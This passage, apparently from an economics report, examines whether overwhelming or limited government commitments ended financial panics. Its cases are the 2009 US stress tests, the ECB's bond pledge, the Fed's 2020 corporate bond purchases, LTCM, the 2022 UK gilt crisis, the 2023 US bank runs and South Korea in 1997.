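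Clark and colleagues write that all nine banks met the requirement in private markets and that the Treasury's new capital program never made an investment. This slightly overstates the private contribution, because the Treasury had agreed to exchange up to $25 billion of its Citigroup preferred shares for common stock, which absorbs losses first. Still, private investors returned quickly. Bank of America dropped its plan for loss protection on the day of the results, and nine of the tested banks repaid their TARP money in June. SIGTARP's *Exiting TARP Repayments by the Largest Financial Institutions* notes that regulators considered the eight that stayed in the program to be weaker.

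### Which measure restored confidence?

Guarantees are the most likely reason the run stopped in October. The banks that gained most were those whose creditors seemed most likely to withdraw, and the Libor–OIS spread stopped rising around the time of the announcement. But while the guarantee on new debt helped banks borrow, it could not replace the capital they had lost, and Citigroup and Bank of America needed second rescues while it was still in force.

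The 2009 commitment looked overwhelming only after the stress tests had produced a credible and fairly modest estimate of what the largest banks needed. Clark and colleagues count $600 billion that these banks could draw on: the remaining $100 billion of TARP money, $200 billion of existing government shares that could become common stock, and $300 billion of junior private claims. That was more than three times the $178 billion the banks turned out to need, but less than the New York Fed's extreme projection of $684 billion, and half of it would have come from private investors.

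This favors disclosure as an explanation, but the timing fits poorly. Clark and colleagues noticed investors starting to understand the plan around March 2, after the Citigroup exchange, and they date the turn in the market for mortgage securities to an announcement in late March. The test results weren't published until May 7, so their publication can't have started the recovery, though investors may have been anticipating them. The officials also believed that tests without a promise of capital could have caused runs on whichever banks did badly.

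Near-zero interest rates and government spending must also have helped, because the banks' losses depended on how many borrowers lost their jobs. The Recovery Act, which became law on February 17, provided $712 billion of spending and tax cuts through 2012. But that spring unemployment was still rising, almost exactly as in the stress-test scenario, and house prices were still falling. If these policies restored confidence in the banks by May, they did so mainly by persuading investors that a depression had become unlikely.

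Nobody can say exactly how much each measure helped, partly because so much happened at once. The authorities announced the capital and guarantees together in October. On February 10 they announced the stress tests, the promise of capital, and the expansion of a lending program for consumer and business credit from $200 billion to as much as $1 trillion. That program never had more than about $50 billion in loans outstanding, but its announcement may have raised the prices of assets that banks owned. Comparing capital injections across many countries provides more cases, but other governments also tend to combine their measures.

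The measures depended on one another, so better data would not fully solve the problem. Publishing a bank's capital gap is dangerous unless someone will fill it, and a promise to fill every gap is hard to believe when nobody knows how large the gaps are. Government spending made both steps safer by reducing the banks' likely losses. One measure on its own may therefore have done little, or even caused harm, although removing it from the combination could have done great damage.

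### Overwhelming force or escalation?

The officials of 2009 believed they were using overwhelming force. Obama told them to "Do Sweden, not Japan", and Summers invoked Colin Powell's doctrine. They rejected relaxing the rules for banks and waiting for them to rebuild themselves through earnings.

The government's response was gradual at first and became more forceful as the crisis deepened and Congress granted new powers, according to Brookings, whose account comes from a project led by Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson. The government put $125 billion into banks, then gave two of them $40 billion more, and only then promised capital without a limit. Some individual measures, however, did fit the definition of overwhelming force. The Treasury's guarantee of money market funds covered about $3.2 trillion, far more than investors were withdrawing.

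The stress tests were also incremental, in that officials measured how much capital the banks needed before providing it. They could take three months to do this because the debt guarantee and the open-ended promise of capital were already protecting the banks. The small steps taken in 2008 had left creditors exposed while officials were still learning what was needed.

The officials also prepared for the possibility that the promise of capital would not be enough. While supervisors ran the tests, Clark and colleagues prepared a plan with the FDIC to move hundreds of billions of dollars of bad assets out of a failing bank, with almost unlimited FDIC financing. They said little about it in public for fear of causing alarm. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had approved the plan. It needed only Geithner's signature, but he never had to sign it.

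## Pledges to buy bonds: the euro area in 2010–2012 and the United States in 2020

In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) offered to buy the bonds of struggling euro area governments without a preset limit. The offer went unused, as had the US Treasury's open-ended promise of bank capital in 2009. The European case looks like the clearest success for overwhelming force, because two years of smaller measures had failed to end the crisis.

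### Why a euro area government is open to a run

Like a bank, a government owes money that falls due before its main asset, future taxes, comes in. If investors stop lending to a government that borrows in its own currency, its central bank can create money and buy its bonds. Euro area governments do not control the central bank that creates their money. De Grauwe argues in *Governance of a Fragile Eurozone* that joining the euro therefore put them in the position of emerging economies, which markets can force into default. In a VoxEU column, he writes that investors who fear Spain will run out of euros sell its bonds, which can cause the shortage they feared, whereas Britain can't run out of pounds in this way.

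Suppose a government has to refinance 100 of debt for a year. It has a four in five chance of a good year, in which it could repay up to 120. In a bad year it could repay only 105. If it owes more than it can repay, it defaults, and its lenders recover 60. Lenders want an average return of 2 percent.

Whether the government defaults in a bad year depends on what lenders expect. If they all expect repayment, they charge 2 percent. The government then owes 102 on a loan of 100, which it can pay even in a bad year. If they expect a default in a bad year, they must charge 12.5 percent to make up for the risk. The government then owes 112.5 and defaults if the year is bad.

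Now suppose the central bank offers to buy some of this debt at 2 percent. If it buys 40 and the other lenders still charge 12.5 percent, the government owes 108.3 and defaults in a bad year. If the central bank is ready to buy 72, the government would owe just under 105 even if the others still charged 12.5 percent, and it can always pay that. The other lenders then face no risk of default, so they accept 2 percent and the central bank doesn't have to buy anything.

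The offer works only for a government that could repay at a normal interest rate. If this government could pay only 95 in a bad year, it would default even at 2 percent, and the central bank would share the loss. Gilbert (2019), in *Euro area sovereign risk spillovers before and after the ECB's OMT announcement*, adds that a government with little debt faces no such run, because repaying even at a high interest rate is cheaper for it than defaulting.

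### Two years of partial measures

In May 2010 euro area governments and the IMF agreed to lend Greece €110 billion. On May 9 the governments agreed to create a temporary rescue fund, the European Financial Stability Facility, which could lend to other members. The next day the ECB announced the Securities Markets Programme, under which it would buy the bonds of distressed governments from investors. It did not say how much it would buy.

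The purchases were modest. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2018), in *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, report that the ECB held about €75 billion of bonds by July 2011, apparently all Greek, Irish and Portuguese. By then Ireland and Portugal had needed rescue loans too. The ECB extended the program to Italy and Spain on August 7, 2011, and its holdings peaked at €219.5 billion in February 2012. At the end of 2012 it owned €103 billion of Italian bonds and €44 billion of Spanish bonds, between 6 and 7 percent of each government's debt.

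In December 2011 the ECB also offered banks three-year loans in any amount, as long as they could post collateral. Banks borrowed €489 billion that month and €530 billion in February. Almost half of this replaced other ECB loans, so banks' total borrowing from the ECB rose by about €520 billion. Banks used some of the money to buy government bonds. Between September 2011 and June 2012, Spanish banks added €66 billion of Spanish government debt, about a tenth of the total outstanding, and Italian banks added €86 billion of Italian debt.

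These steps did not restore confidence. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it at its current price, so it shows what a government would pay to borrow. Two-year yields in Italy and Spain peaked at around 7 percent in autumn 2011, after the ECB had started buying their bonds. Greek yields passed 200 percent before Greece defaulted in early 2012.

The purchases may even have harmed other lenders, because investors expected governments to repay the ECB first. In the example, suppose the central bank buys 40 of the debt and has first claim. In a bad year it takes 40.8 of the 60 that lenders recover, leaving 19.2 for people who lent 60. They would have to charge 19.5 percent instead of 12.5 percent to cover this risk.

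Some evidence fits this account. *How effective were the ECB's policies to reduce default risk?*, a World Economic Forum article by the economists Marcel Fratzscher and Malte Rieth, reports a statistical analysis of what investors paid to insure bank and government debt between 2003 and 2013. It estimates that announcing the bond purchases lowered the cost of insuring bank debt by 80 basis points, but that the purchases themselves raised it by 209. The second estimate is less reliable, because the ECB bought most when markets were at their worst. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite Eser and Schwaab, who had the ECB's own records and found that purchases lowered the yields of the bonds it bought.

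### Draghi's pledge and its terms

Draghi made his pledge at an investment conference in London on July 26, 2012. The famous sentence starts with a restriction: "Within our mandate, the ECB is ready to do whatever it takes". *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference* (Draghi, 2012) records that, before the pledge, he spoke at length about what governments had done. They had cut deficits, begun reforms, and committed themselves at a June summit to closer union, including a single supervisor for the euro area's banks.

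Part of the extra interest that some governments paid reflected the fear that their countries would leave the euro and repay their debts in a weaker currency. Economists call this redenomination risk. Draghi then argued that this risk fell within the ECB's legal mandate because it kept the bank's interest rate policy from working in those countries.

The legal argument mattered because European treaties rule out government bailouts and forbid the ECB to finance governments. The commentary *ECB Bond Purchases* notes that many people thought the ECB was really conducting fiscal policy, which the rules did not allow. German critics challenged the program in court, and the European Court of Justice upheld it in 2015.

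The ECB outlined the program on August 2 and published its terms on September 6. The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) sets no limit in advance on the amount of purchases, which would focus on bonds with one to three years left to run. The ECB gave up any claim to repayment ahead of other investors and said it would withdraw as much money from the economy as the purchases added. It also ended its earlier purchase program.

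A government could get this help only if it was in a rescue program with strict conditions, run by the temporary fund or by its permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism. The ECB kept full discretion over whether to start buying, and it would stop if the government broke the conditions.

These terms make the program an odd example of overwhelming force. The amount was unlimited, but a government had to apply, accept conditions and win the approval of others. Saka, Fuertes and Kalotychou (2015) note in *ECB Policy and Eurozone Fragility* that members of the permanent fund had to agree unanimously that a country's debt was sustainable. Germany could therefore veto each use.

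If the ECB had carried out its threat to stop buying in the middle of a crisis, it could have started the run that the program was supposed to prevent. Investors who doubted that it would do so had reason to treat its promise to buy bonds as nearly unconditional. No government applied to the program, so nobody knows whether those investors were right.

### How much did borrowing costs fall?

Economists have mostly judged the pledge by event studies, which measure how prices moved in a short period around an announcement. In one such study, Altavilla and other ECB researchers used data from 2007 to early 2013 and adjusted for other financial news. They found that the three announcements between July and September 2012 lowered two-year Italian and Spanish yields by about 200 basis points, while German and French yields did not change (summarized in Bergman, Hutchison and Jensen, 2019, *European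 policy and markets*).

Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured the change in yields over two days around each announcement, so they can also compare the pledge with the earlier purchases.

| Announcement | Italy | Spain | Portugal | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchases, May 10, 2010 | −80 | −87 | −378 | −289 |
| Purchases extended to Italy and Spain, August 7, 2011 | −103 | −115 | −172 | −281 |
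| Draghi's speech, July 26, 2012 | −116 | −113 | +12 | −57 |
| Outline of the new program, August 2, 2012 | −64 | −98 | −21 | −13 |
| Terms of the new program, September 6, 2012 | −21 | −37 | −65 | +5 |

*Change in two-year government bond yields over two days, in basis points.*

For Italy, the two announcements of limited purchases lowered yields by 183 basis points in total, and the three announcements of the unlimited program lowered them by 201. For Spain, the totals were 202 and 248. For Portugal and Ireland, which were already in rescue programs by 2012, the limited purchases lowered yields far more than the unlimited program did. Judged by these two-day changes alone, the limited purchases worked about as well as the unlimited program.

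The purchases look worse over a longer period. Italian and Spanish yields climbed again within months of the August 2011 announcement, whereas the cost of insuring government debt kept falling after July 2012. The pledge also worked without the ECB buying any bonds, while the earlier program had used more than €200 billion. European shares rose about 13 percent around the pledge and only 4 percent around the purchases, which suggests that investors expected the pledge to help the wider economy much more.

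Other news came out around the same time as the ECB's announcements, so the dates don't fully isolate the effects of its actions. Governments agreed on the rescue fund the day before the ECB announced its first purchases. On July 27, 2012, within the two days around Draghi's speech, the leaders of Germany and France declared they would do everything to protect the euro area. Some of the fall in yields may therefore reflect German support for the euro rather than the ECB's promise. Event studies can also understate an announcement's effect if investors partly expected it.

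Other methods give smaller effects. Bergman and colleagues studied the cost of insuring the government debt of Portugal, Ireland, Italy and Spain from January 2009 to September 4, 2012, controlling for global changes in investors' appetite for risk. They estimate effects of about 16 basis points for the first purchases and 14 for the new program. The largest estimated effect, 25 basis points, came from a set of rules for closer European scrutiny of national budgets. These are average daily changes over three days, so the total effects are about three times as large. Draghi's speech, which they counted separately, is not among the announcements with a statistically significant effect.

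Fratzscher and Rieth rank the program first among the ECB's measures, with a fall of 56 basis points for government debt across the euro area. The other study's 14 basis points a day over three days adds up to 42, so the two results are closer than they look. Both studies measure five-year insurance or average effects over many countries, whereas the figure of 200 basis points comes from the two-year bonds of the two countries that had the most to gain.

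Bergman and colleagues conclude that many policies, ending with the new program, together calmed the crisis. Their estimate for the budget rules rests on one announcement, so other news could explain it. Even so, it would be hard to show that the pledge alone calmed the crisis. In a simpler comparison, the cost of insuring government debt fell by 37 basis points over the three days around announcements of the single bank supervisor, one of the reforms Draghi cited in his speech.

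### A cure for panic or a hidden subsidy?

Yields could have fallen because the pledge removed the danger of a self-fulfilling run, or because investors expected taxpayers in stronger countries to cover the losses of weaker ones. Only the first explanation would support the claim that a big enough promise can be nearly free.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues split the fall in yields into three parts. The first was default risk, which they measured using bonds that Italy, Spain and Portugal had issued in dollars under foreign law, because these would stay in dollars whatever happened to the euro. The second was the fear of a new currency, which they measured using the bonds and default insurance of safe companies, such as the Italian energy firm Eni. They attributed the rest to trouble in the market itself, for example because many of the usual buyers had withdrawn.

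For the purchases and the pledge combined, market trouble accounted for half of the fall in yields, default risk for 37 percent, and redenomination risk for only 13 percent. In Italy, the main method shows almost no fall in redenomination risk. Draghi had based his legal case largely on that risk, but the program seems to have worked mainly in other ways. However, the share assigned to market trouble is a remainder, so it includes whatever the other two measures missed.

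Evidence on contagion gives more support to the panic explanation. Saka and colleagues compared the year before Draghi's speech with the year after. Before the speech, news from Spain moved the cost of insuring Italian, French, Belgian and Austrian debt, but afterwards it did not. Government debt and other economic fundamentals also explained insurance costs better after the speech.

Spain may have produced less alarming news after July 2012. To account for this, Gilbert measured how far Spanish and Italian yields moved in the minutes around each piece of domestic news, then traced how a shock of a given size spread to other countries over the following days. Before the program, the effects usually peaked after two or three days. After it, they disappeared for countries outside the crisis and became smaller and shorter among the weak countries.

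A subsidy could also reduce contagion, since investors who expect a bailout have less reason to react to bad news. But a subsidy should also have made German debt look riskier, and Fratzscher and Rieth find that the cost of insuring German government debt fell by 8 basis points. Krishnamurthy and colleagues put the benefits of the purchases and the pledge at around €1 trillion and the cost to taxpayers in stronger countries at no more than €275 billion. Beck, an editor of the journal that published their paper, explains that they reached the cost figure by assuming that the whole rise in the value of weaker countries' bonds reflected expected transfers. The benefits are mostly gains in share prices, which reflect what investors hoped for at the time. Still, the evidence suggests that the pledge worked mainly by reducing panic and partly as a subsidy.

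### Could a pledge have worked in 2010?

If the pledge cost nothing in 2012, making it two years earlier might have spared Europe much of the crisis. Euro area governments were already vulnerable to runs in 2010. Investors also responded strongly that May to a program with no stated size, before they saw from the ECB's small purchases how limited it was.

The main objection to an earlier pledge is that Greece defaulted even after receiving rescue loans, so a promise to buy its bonds at normal interest rates would have transferred losses to the ECB. Gilbert points out that the 2012 program was never meant for insolvent governments, which would have had to restructure their debts before getting help. In 2010 the ECB would have needed to say that Spain and Italy qualified but Greece did not, at a time when Greek debt was what frightened investors. By July 2012 Greece had already restructured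 its debts to private lenders.

The ECB also lacked a way to impose conditions. The temporary rescue fund began work only in June 2010. Governments agreed to create the permanent one that December and signed its treaty in February 2012. The treaty took effect on September 27, three weeks after the ECB published the terms of its program. The ECB could have promised to buy bonds without conditions, but that would have looked much more like the bailouts that the EU treaties prohibit.

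Germany's consent would also have been harder to win. Even in 2012 one member of the ECB's governing council voted against the program. Currency Thoughts' *ECB Fleshes Out a New Facility to Buy Sovereign Bonds* (2012) identified the dissenter as "presumably Germany". By then two years of crisis had produced budget rules, rescue funds and reforms that made the risk easier for German leaders to accept. Similarly, the US Congress approved the bank rescue in 2008 only after seeing the damage.

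A pledge limited to solvent countries might have been possible from the summer of 2010, and it could have helped most in August 2011, when investors lost confidence in Italy and Spain. It probably would not have saved Greece. We can only guess whether investors would have believed it without the later reforms and German backing.

### Stronger banks and weak borrowers

European banks owned large amounts of government bonds, so the pledge increased their capital by raising bond prices. Acharya, Eisert and colleagues (2018) found in *Whatever It Takes* that banks still short of capital lent more to struggling firms that already owed them money, which let the banks avoid admitting losses on old loans. These "zombie" firms mostly saved the cash, and their investment and employment did not rise. Healthy firms in industries with many zombies suffered, which slowed the recovery.

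This is a real drawback of the pledge, although better policy could have reduced it. The banks that gained most from the pledge were those that owned the most bonds of weak governments, not necessarily those with the largest capital shortfalls. In 2009, by contrast, American regulators had measured each large bank's shortfall and made the bank fill it. The European experience suggests that a backstop can end a run without repairing the institutions that lack capital.

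### The Federal Reserve's corporate bond purchases

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors sold even the bonds of strong American companies. On March 23 the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. The law did not let it buy them directly, so it lent to special companies that bought them, and the Treasury provided money to absorb the first losses. Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2023), in *Whatever It Takes?*, put the initial limit at $300 billion. On April 9 the Federal Reserve more than doubled the limit and added some riskier bonds, known as high-yield bonds.

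The Federal Reserve's purchases came to only about $15 billion, but the announcement raised the value of corporate bonds by $500 billion to $1 trillion. Either small purchases had an extraordinarily large effect or investors expected the Federal Reserve to buy far more if the market got worse.

Haddad and colleagues used option prices to distinguish between these explanations. A put option pays its owner if an asset falls below a set price, so its cost reflects what investors expect in bad outcomes. The costs of options with different set prices show how likely investors think each future price is. Suppose that before the announcement, investors saw a one in ten chance that a bond index at 100 would fall below 70 within three months, and afterwards they saw the same chance that it would fall below 94.5. If the Federal Reserve's help keeps outcomes in the same order from worst to best, investors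 must expect it to raise the index by 35 percent in that bad outcome.

That is close to what they found. If bond prices would otherwise have fallen by 30 percent, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise them by about 35 percent. If prices would have risen by 10 percent anyway, investors expected the Fed to add only 1 percent. The expectation of extra support in bad outcomes accounted for 53 percent of the price rise on the day of the announcement.

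Haddad and colleagues then estimated the purchases that investors seemed to expect, assuming that each dollar spent has the same effect on prices in good and bad markets. If that effect is fairly large, investors expected $500 billion of purchases if prices fell by 30 percent, $80 billion if they stayed the same and $16 billion if they rose by 10 percent. The last figure is close to what the Federal Reserve bought as the market recovered. The rival explanation, that each dollar has a larger effect in bad markets, is implausible because buying 1 percent of all corporate bonds in a bad market would have to raise their price by about 200 percent.

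The method assumes that the announcement did not change the return investors demand for bearing risk. If it had made them more willing to take risks in general, shares and high-yield bonds should have risen too, but they did not. Allowing for a change among specialist bond investors reduces the estimated support by about a third, but the support is still much larger in bad outcomes.

A fair account of the program has to include what it could have cost, as well as the very small amount the Federal Reserve spent. Option prices suggest about a one in five chance that purchases would have been some 30 times as large as they were. On those figures, investors expected purchases of roughly $100 billion on average. Option prices exaggerate the chance of bad outcomes, however, because investors pay extra for protection.

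Haddad and colleagues applied the same method to Draghi's speech, but used options on European shares because none were available for those years on the bonds of the riskier euro area governments. The expectation of extra support in bad outcomes explained only 9 percent of the market's reaction to the speech, compared with 37 percent for the August 2 announcement and 20 percent for the September 6 one. Investors seem to have become more confident of a backstop once they saw how it would work. The figure for the first bond purchases in May 2010 was 21 percent, so investors may already have expected the ECB to do more if things got worse. For the American bank rescue of October 2008, it was 46 percent.

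### How promises change later expectations

Haddad and colleagues suggest that investors continued to expect the Federal Reserve to step in again after the emergency ended. Before April 2020, the risk of a crash in corporate bonds, as measured by option prices, rose and fell with the risk of a crash in shares, but afterwards that link disappeared. Spreads on safe companies' bonds fell to their lowest level in a decade, although option prices still implied that these companies were riskier than usual. Haddad and colleagues also cite studies showing that companies issued unusually large amounts of bonds.

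This is the moral hazard that critics of rescues predict. But low spreads could also reflect other government support in 2020. Haddad and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2023 draft that promises "persistently distort" prices, but in the version published in 2025 they wrote only that promises "alter" them.

A credible promise also makes later announcements look weaker. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of US government bonds within three weeks, but the announcement moved their yields much less than its first such program had in 2008 and 2009. Investors had probably expected it to act. The Bank of Canada lowered yields that same month when it announced its first large program of this kind. When investors already rely on such a program, officials may see a small reaction and wrongly conclude that the tool has stopped working. Withdrawing the promise could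 then do more damage than the small reaction suggested. In June 2013, when the Federal Reserve signaled that it would buy fewer government bonds, their prices fell sharply, and option prices showed that investors also expected less help if the market got worse.

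## Limited measures that worked and large commitments that failed

Five cases seem to contradict the doctrine of overwhelming force, which implies that small measures worsen a panic and large ones end it. In 1998, 2022 and 2023, American and British authorities contained emergencies with measures that had narrow targets or firm limits. In 1997 South Korea received what was then the largest international rescue package, and in 2008 Ireland guaranteed nearly all the debts of its main banks, but both crises continued.

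### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund that borrowed heavily to bet on differences between interest rates. When corporate bonds paid unusually high interest compared with Treasury bonds, for example, it bought corporate bonds and bet against Treasuries, expecting the gap to narrow. On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payments on some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened instead. By the end of August the fund had lost 52 percent of its investors' money since the start of the year, and over the next three weeks it tried to raise more but failed.

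In *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told Congress he had feared that if LTCM defaulted, its more than 75 trading partners would all try to close out their contracts with it at once and might lose several billion dollars. He didn't think those losses alone justified getting involved. He was mainly concerned that the rush would hurt investors who had never dealt with LTCM, and that some credit markets might stop working for a day or longer.

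On September 22 the New York Fed called in Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, and the Swiss bank UBS joined them. They considered taking over LTCM's positions, decided this wasn't feasible, and drew up a plan for a joint investment instead. The next morning another group of investors offered to buy the portfolio, and McDonough suspended the talks until that offer lapsed at 12:30. By evening 14 firms had agreed to take part in the joint investment and two had declined. Liu, in a history for the Federal Reserve, puts their investment at $3.6 billion. In return they received 90 percent of the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service, and its original owners lost most of what they had left. The Federal Reserve made no loans or guarantees. The rescue gave LTCM time to sell its holdings in an orderly way.

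Supporters of measured steps can point out that the creditors paid for the rescue, which limited moral hazard, as Liu notes. Advocates of overwhelming force can answer that their doctrine never covered the failure of a single fund, and that $3.6 billion met all of this fund's needs. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates three times between late September and mid-November, so the private rescue did not calm markets alone.

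The extent of the danger is also unclear. McDonough said he might have judged the risks differently if markets had not already been under strain. Geithner makes the broader point that a modest firm's failure in a fragile system can matter more than a large firm's failure in a stable one.

An alarm that ends well after a small measure may have been false. Suppose half of all alarms signal real panics, the other half would fade without help, and a small measure stops 40 percent of the real panics. Of 100 alarms met with that measure, 70 end well: the 50 false alarms and 20 real panics. Someone who knows only that an alarm ended well should put the chance that the danger was real at 29 percent, down from 50 percent. If a strong measure stops 90 percent of real panics, the same calculation gives 47 percent. A good outcome is therefore some evidence that the alarm was false, and it is stronger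 evidence after a small measure than after a strong one.

### The British bond market, 2022

British pension funds owe payments decades into the future. The present value of these obligations moves with the price of long-dated gilts (British government bonds). To keep their assets in line with these obligations, many pension funds use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more gilts.

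Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained the danger to Parliament with a simplified example. Suppose an LDI fund holds 100 of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money. If gilt prices fall by 30 percent, it has 70 of gilts and 50 of debt, which leaves a cushion of only 20. To bring its debt back to half the value of its gilts, it must repay some of the debt, either by selling 30 of gilts or by obtaining 15 from the pension funds that own it. Those pension funds may be better off, because the value of the pensions they owe has fallen by more than their assets. But many of them can't supply cash within days. If their LDI funds all sell gilts, prices fall further, which forces more sales.

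This began to happen after September 23, 2022, when the government announced large tax cuts. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by 130 basis points in three trading days. LDI managers' warnings implied that they would soon have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. By the evening of September 27, several managers expected their funds would soon owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up the next morning.

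On September 28 the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts every weekday until October 14, or £65 billion in total. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day.

*Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Bank limited its purchases. Before each auction, the Bank set a secret minimum yield relative to the market and rejected any offer below it. Investors who did not urgently need to sell therefore had little reason to use the scheme. In the first six auctions, the Bank bought only £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion offered.

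The trouble then spread to index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation. LDI funds had been selling these heavily, and by October 10 almost nobody would buy them. The Bank doubled its daily limit for the last five auctions, raising its total spending limit to £90 billion, and on October 11 it added index-linked gilts to the scheme. The governor repeated that the deadline was final, and LDI funds sold more. The Bank stopped on October 14 as planned, after buying £19.3 billion of gilts. It had sold them all by January 12, 2023.

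This case fits both positions. The Bank offered to buy £65 billion of bonds, more than the £50 billion of feared sales, and promised to buy on whatever scale was necessary. Alexander and colleagues say that staff meant the daily limit to be more than sufficient, and that announcing a large figure may have reduced the amount the Bank had to buy. This is Geithner's argument for money in the window. But the Bank bought only the bonds under most pressure, adjusted its terms as it learned, and widened the scheme only when the first version proved too narrow. The Bank of England (2022) stressed that it had not offered a permanent backstop.

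A fixed end date would be dangerous in a bank run, because depositors would have a strong reason to withdraw their money before the protection expired. In this case, the Bank wanted LDI funds to sell assets or raise cash before the deadline, after which they no longer needed help. Alexander and colleagues accept that officials might not be able to set a credible deadline in other emergencies.

They write as Bank staff and call the operation a success. The fall in yields on the first day supports that judgment. The market's recovery after October 14 is weaker evidence, because the government was removing much of the original cause of the selling. The prime minister dismissed the finance minister that day, and his successor canceled most of the tax cuts on October 17.

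### The American bank failures of 2023

When interest rates rose in 2022, the long-term bonds that American banks had bought during the pandemic lost value. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and said it needed new capital. *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025) describes the runs that followed. On March 9, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of SVB's deposits. The bank expected requests for more than $100 billion on March 10, the day regulators closed it. Signature Bank, which served many cryptocurrency firms, lost 20 percent of its deposits that same day, and regulators closed it on March 12.

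Federal insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. On Friday, March 10, the FDIC said that SVB's larger depositors would not immediately get all their money back. But by Sunday the authorities had promised to protect every depositor at both banks. The Federal Reserve also created the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against the face value of their government-backed bonds. A bank that owned a bond with a face value of 100 and a market price of 85 could borrow 100 against it. The Treasury set aside $25 billion to protect the Federal Reserve from losses (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025, *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil*).

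In *Testimony of Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, Yellen (2023) called these actions "decisive and forceful", but she declined to guarantee deposits at every bank. She told senators that large depositors at another failed bank would get the same protection only if supermajorities of the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards, and she herself in consultation with the president, found a systemic risk (Cyprus Mail, 2023). On March 22 she said she had not considered blanket insurance. *UPDATE 3-Yellen says not considering 'blanket insurance' for all U.S. bank deposits* (Lawder and Ayyub, 2023) reports that this contributed to a 15.5 percent fall in the shares of First Republic, another troubled bank. The next day she added that officials would take "additional actions if warranted", which Fortune (2023) interpreted as an effort to avoid a similar market reaction.

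First Republic lost $65 billion of deposits on March 10 and 13. Eleven large banks then deposited $30 billion with it, and withdrawals slowed. Its borrowing from the Federal Reserve peaked at $109 billion. On April 24 it reported that it had lost more deposits than investors expected, and the run resumed. Regulators seized it on May 1 and sold it to JPMorgan, whose bid protected all the depositors. Metrick points out in *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the Panic of 2023* that three of the four largest bank failures in American history happened within those two months. The limited response prevented a general panic but did not save First Republic, which was slightly larger than SVB.

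The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) puts the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors of SVB and Signature at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC is recovering from about 110 larger banking groups. The Star's *Over 1,600 financial firms tap Fed's emergency lending tool* (2025) reports that loans under the Federal Reserve's emergency lending program peaked at $168 billion. Banks repaid all of them. The peak came in early 2024, long after the panic, so it is a poor measure of how much emergency cash banks had needed. Arseneau and colleagues explain that by late 2023 the program's interest rate had fallen below the rate the Federal Reserve paid banks on their balances, and some banks seem to have borrowed to profit from the difference.

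Economists disagree about how far the weakness extended. Kelly and Rose argue that the severe runs were concentrated at six banks that had built their business around cryptocurrency or venture capital. All six had been under pressure since 2022, and four closed while two narrowly survived. Kelly and Rose think uninsured deposits and bond losses are poor predictors of which banks suffered runs. If they are right, the panic might have stayed small even without much help.

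*Pricing Tail Risks* (Seay and Kimble, 2025) studied the share prices of 297 other banks. Banks exposed to venture capital or cryptocurrency did worse immediately after SVB failed, but this effect disappeared once the Federal Reserve announced its lending program. Banks that could not meet withdrawals without using up much of their capital continued to do worse, whatever their line of business. The study left out the banks that failed, so its findings don't contradict the claim that those banks were special, but they do suggest that other banks were vulnerable too. Arseneau and colleagues estimate a rough upper bound of $1.85 trillion for the uninsured deposits at risk.

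This case also supports both sides. Officials promised full protection at only two banks, refused to go further and held larger measures in reserve. But any bank could borrow against the full face value of its eligible bonds, and depositors elsewhere had just seen the government rescue people in their position. Yellen said regulators were "likely" to do the same again if a failure threatened to spread. Laeven and Valencia (2008) observe in *The Use of Blanket Guarantees in Banking Crises* that the public may take full protection at one bank as an implicit promise to protect the rest, and that this may have helped several countries avoid a wider crisis. If American depositors reasoned this way, the limited measure worked partly because they expected full protection at their own banks too.

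Arseneau and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, say that the lending program and the protection of depositors together helped avert a crisis. They don't try to separate the two effects, a task they consider extremely difficult, if not impossible.

### South Korea, 1997

South Korean banks had borrowed heavily through short-term dollar loans. After currency crises in Thailand and Indonesia, foreign banks stopped renewing these loans. The Korean central bank could create won but not dollars, and by early December 1997 it had only a few billion dollars of usable reserves.

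On December 3 the IMF announced a package of about $57 billion. The IMF was to lend $21 billion, and two development banks another $14 billion. The United States, Japan and other governments offered the remaining $22 billion or so as a "second line of defense". The won still fell from about 1,200 per dollar to nearly 2,000 by December 23.

Markets had good reason to doubt this commitment. The IMF paid out only about $5.6 billion at first, with the rest to follow in installments. The governments had not said when they would release their share. Korea's short-term foreign debts, including those of its banks' overseas branches, were larger than the entire package. As in Mexico in 1995, the usable money was much less than the headline figure.

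The Korean government had also promised in August to back its banks' foreign debts. Laeven and Valencia explain that foreign lenders may ignore such a promise because they can easily put their money elsewhere. They lose little by leaving, even if the government would have kept its word, but they lose a great deal if they stay and it doesn't.

The turning point came on December 24, when the IMF and the governments said they would speed up $10 billion of the money, and large foreign banks, under pressure from their own authorities, agreed to keep renewing their loans. In January the banks agreed in principle to exchange short-term loans for Korean government-guaranteed loans lasting one to three years, and they eventually exchanged about $22 billion. The governments never had to pay out their second line of defense. Korea still had a deep recession in 1998, when output shrank by about 5 percent.

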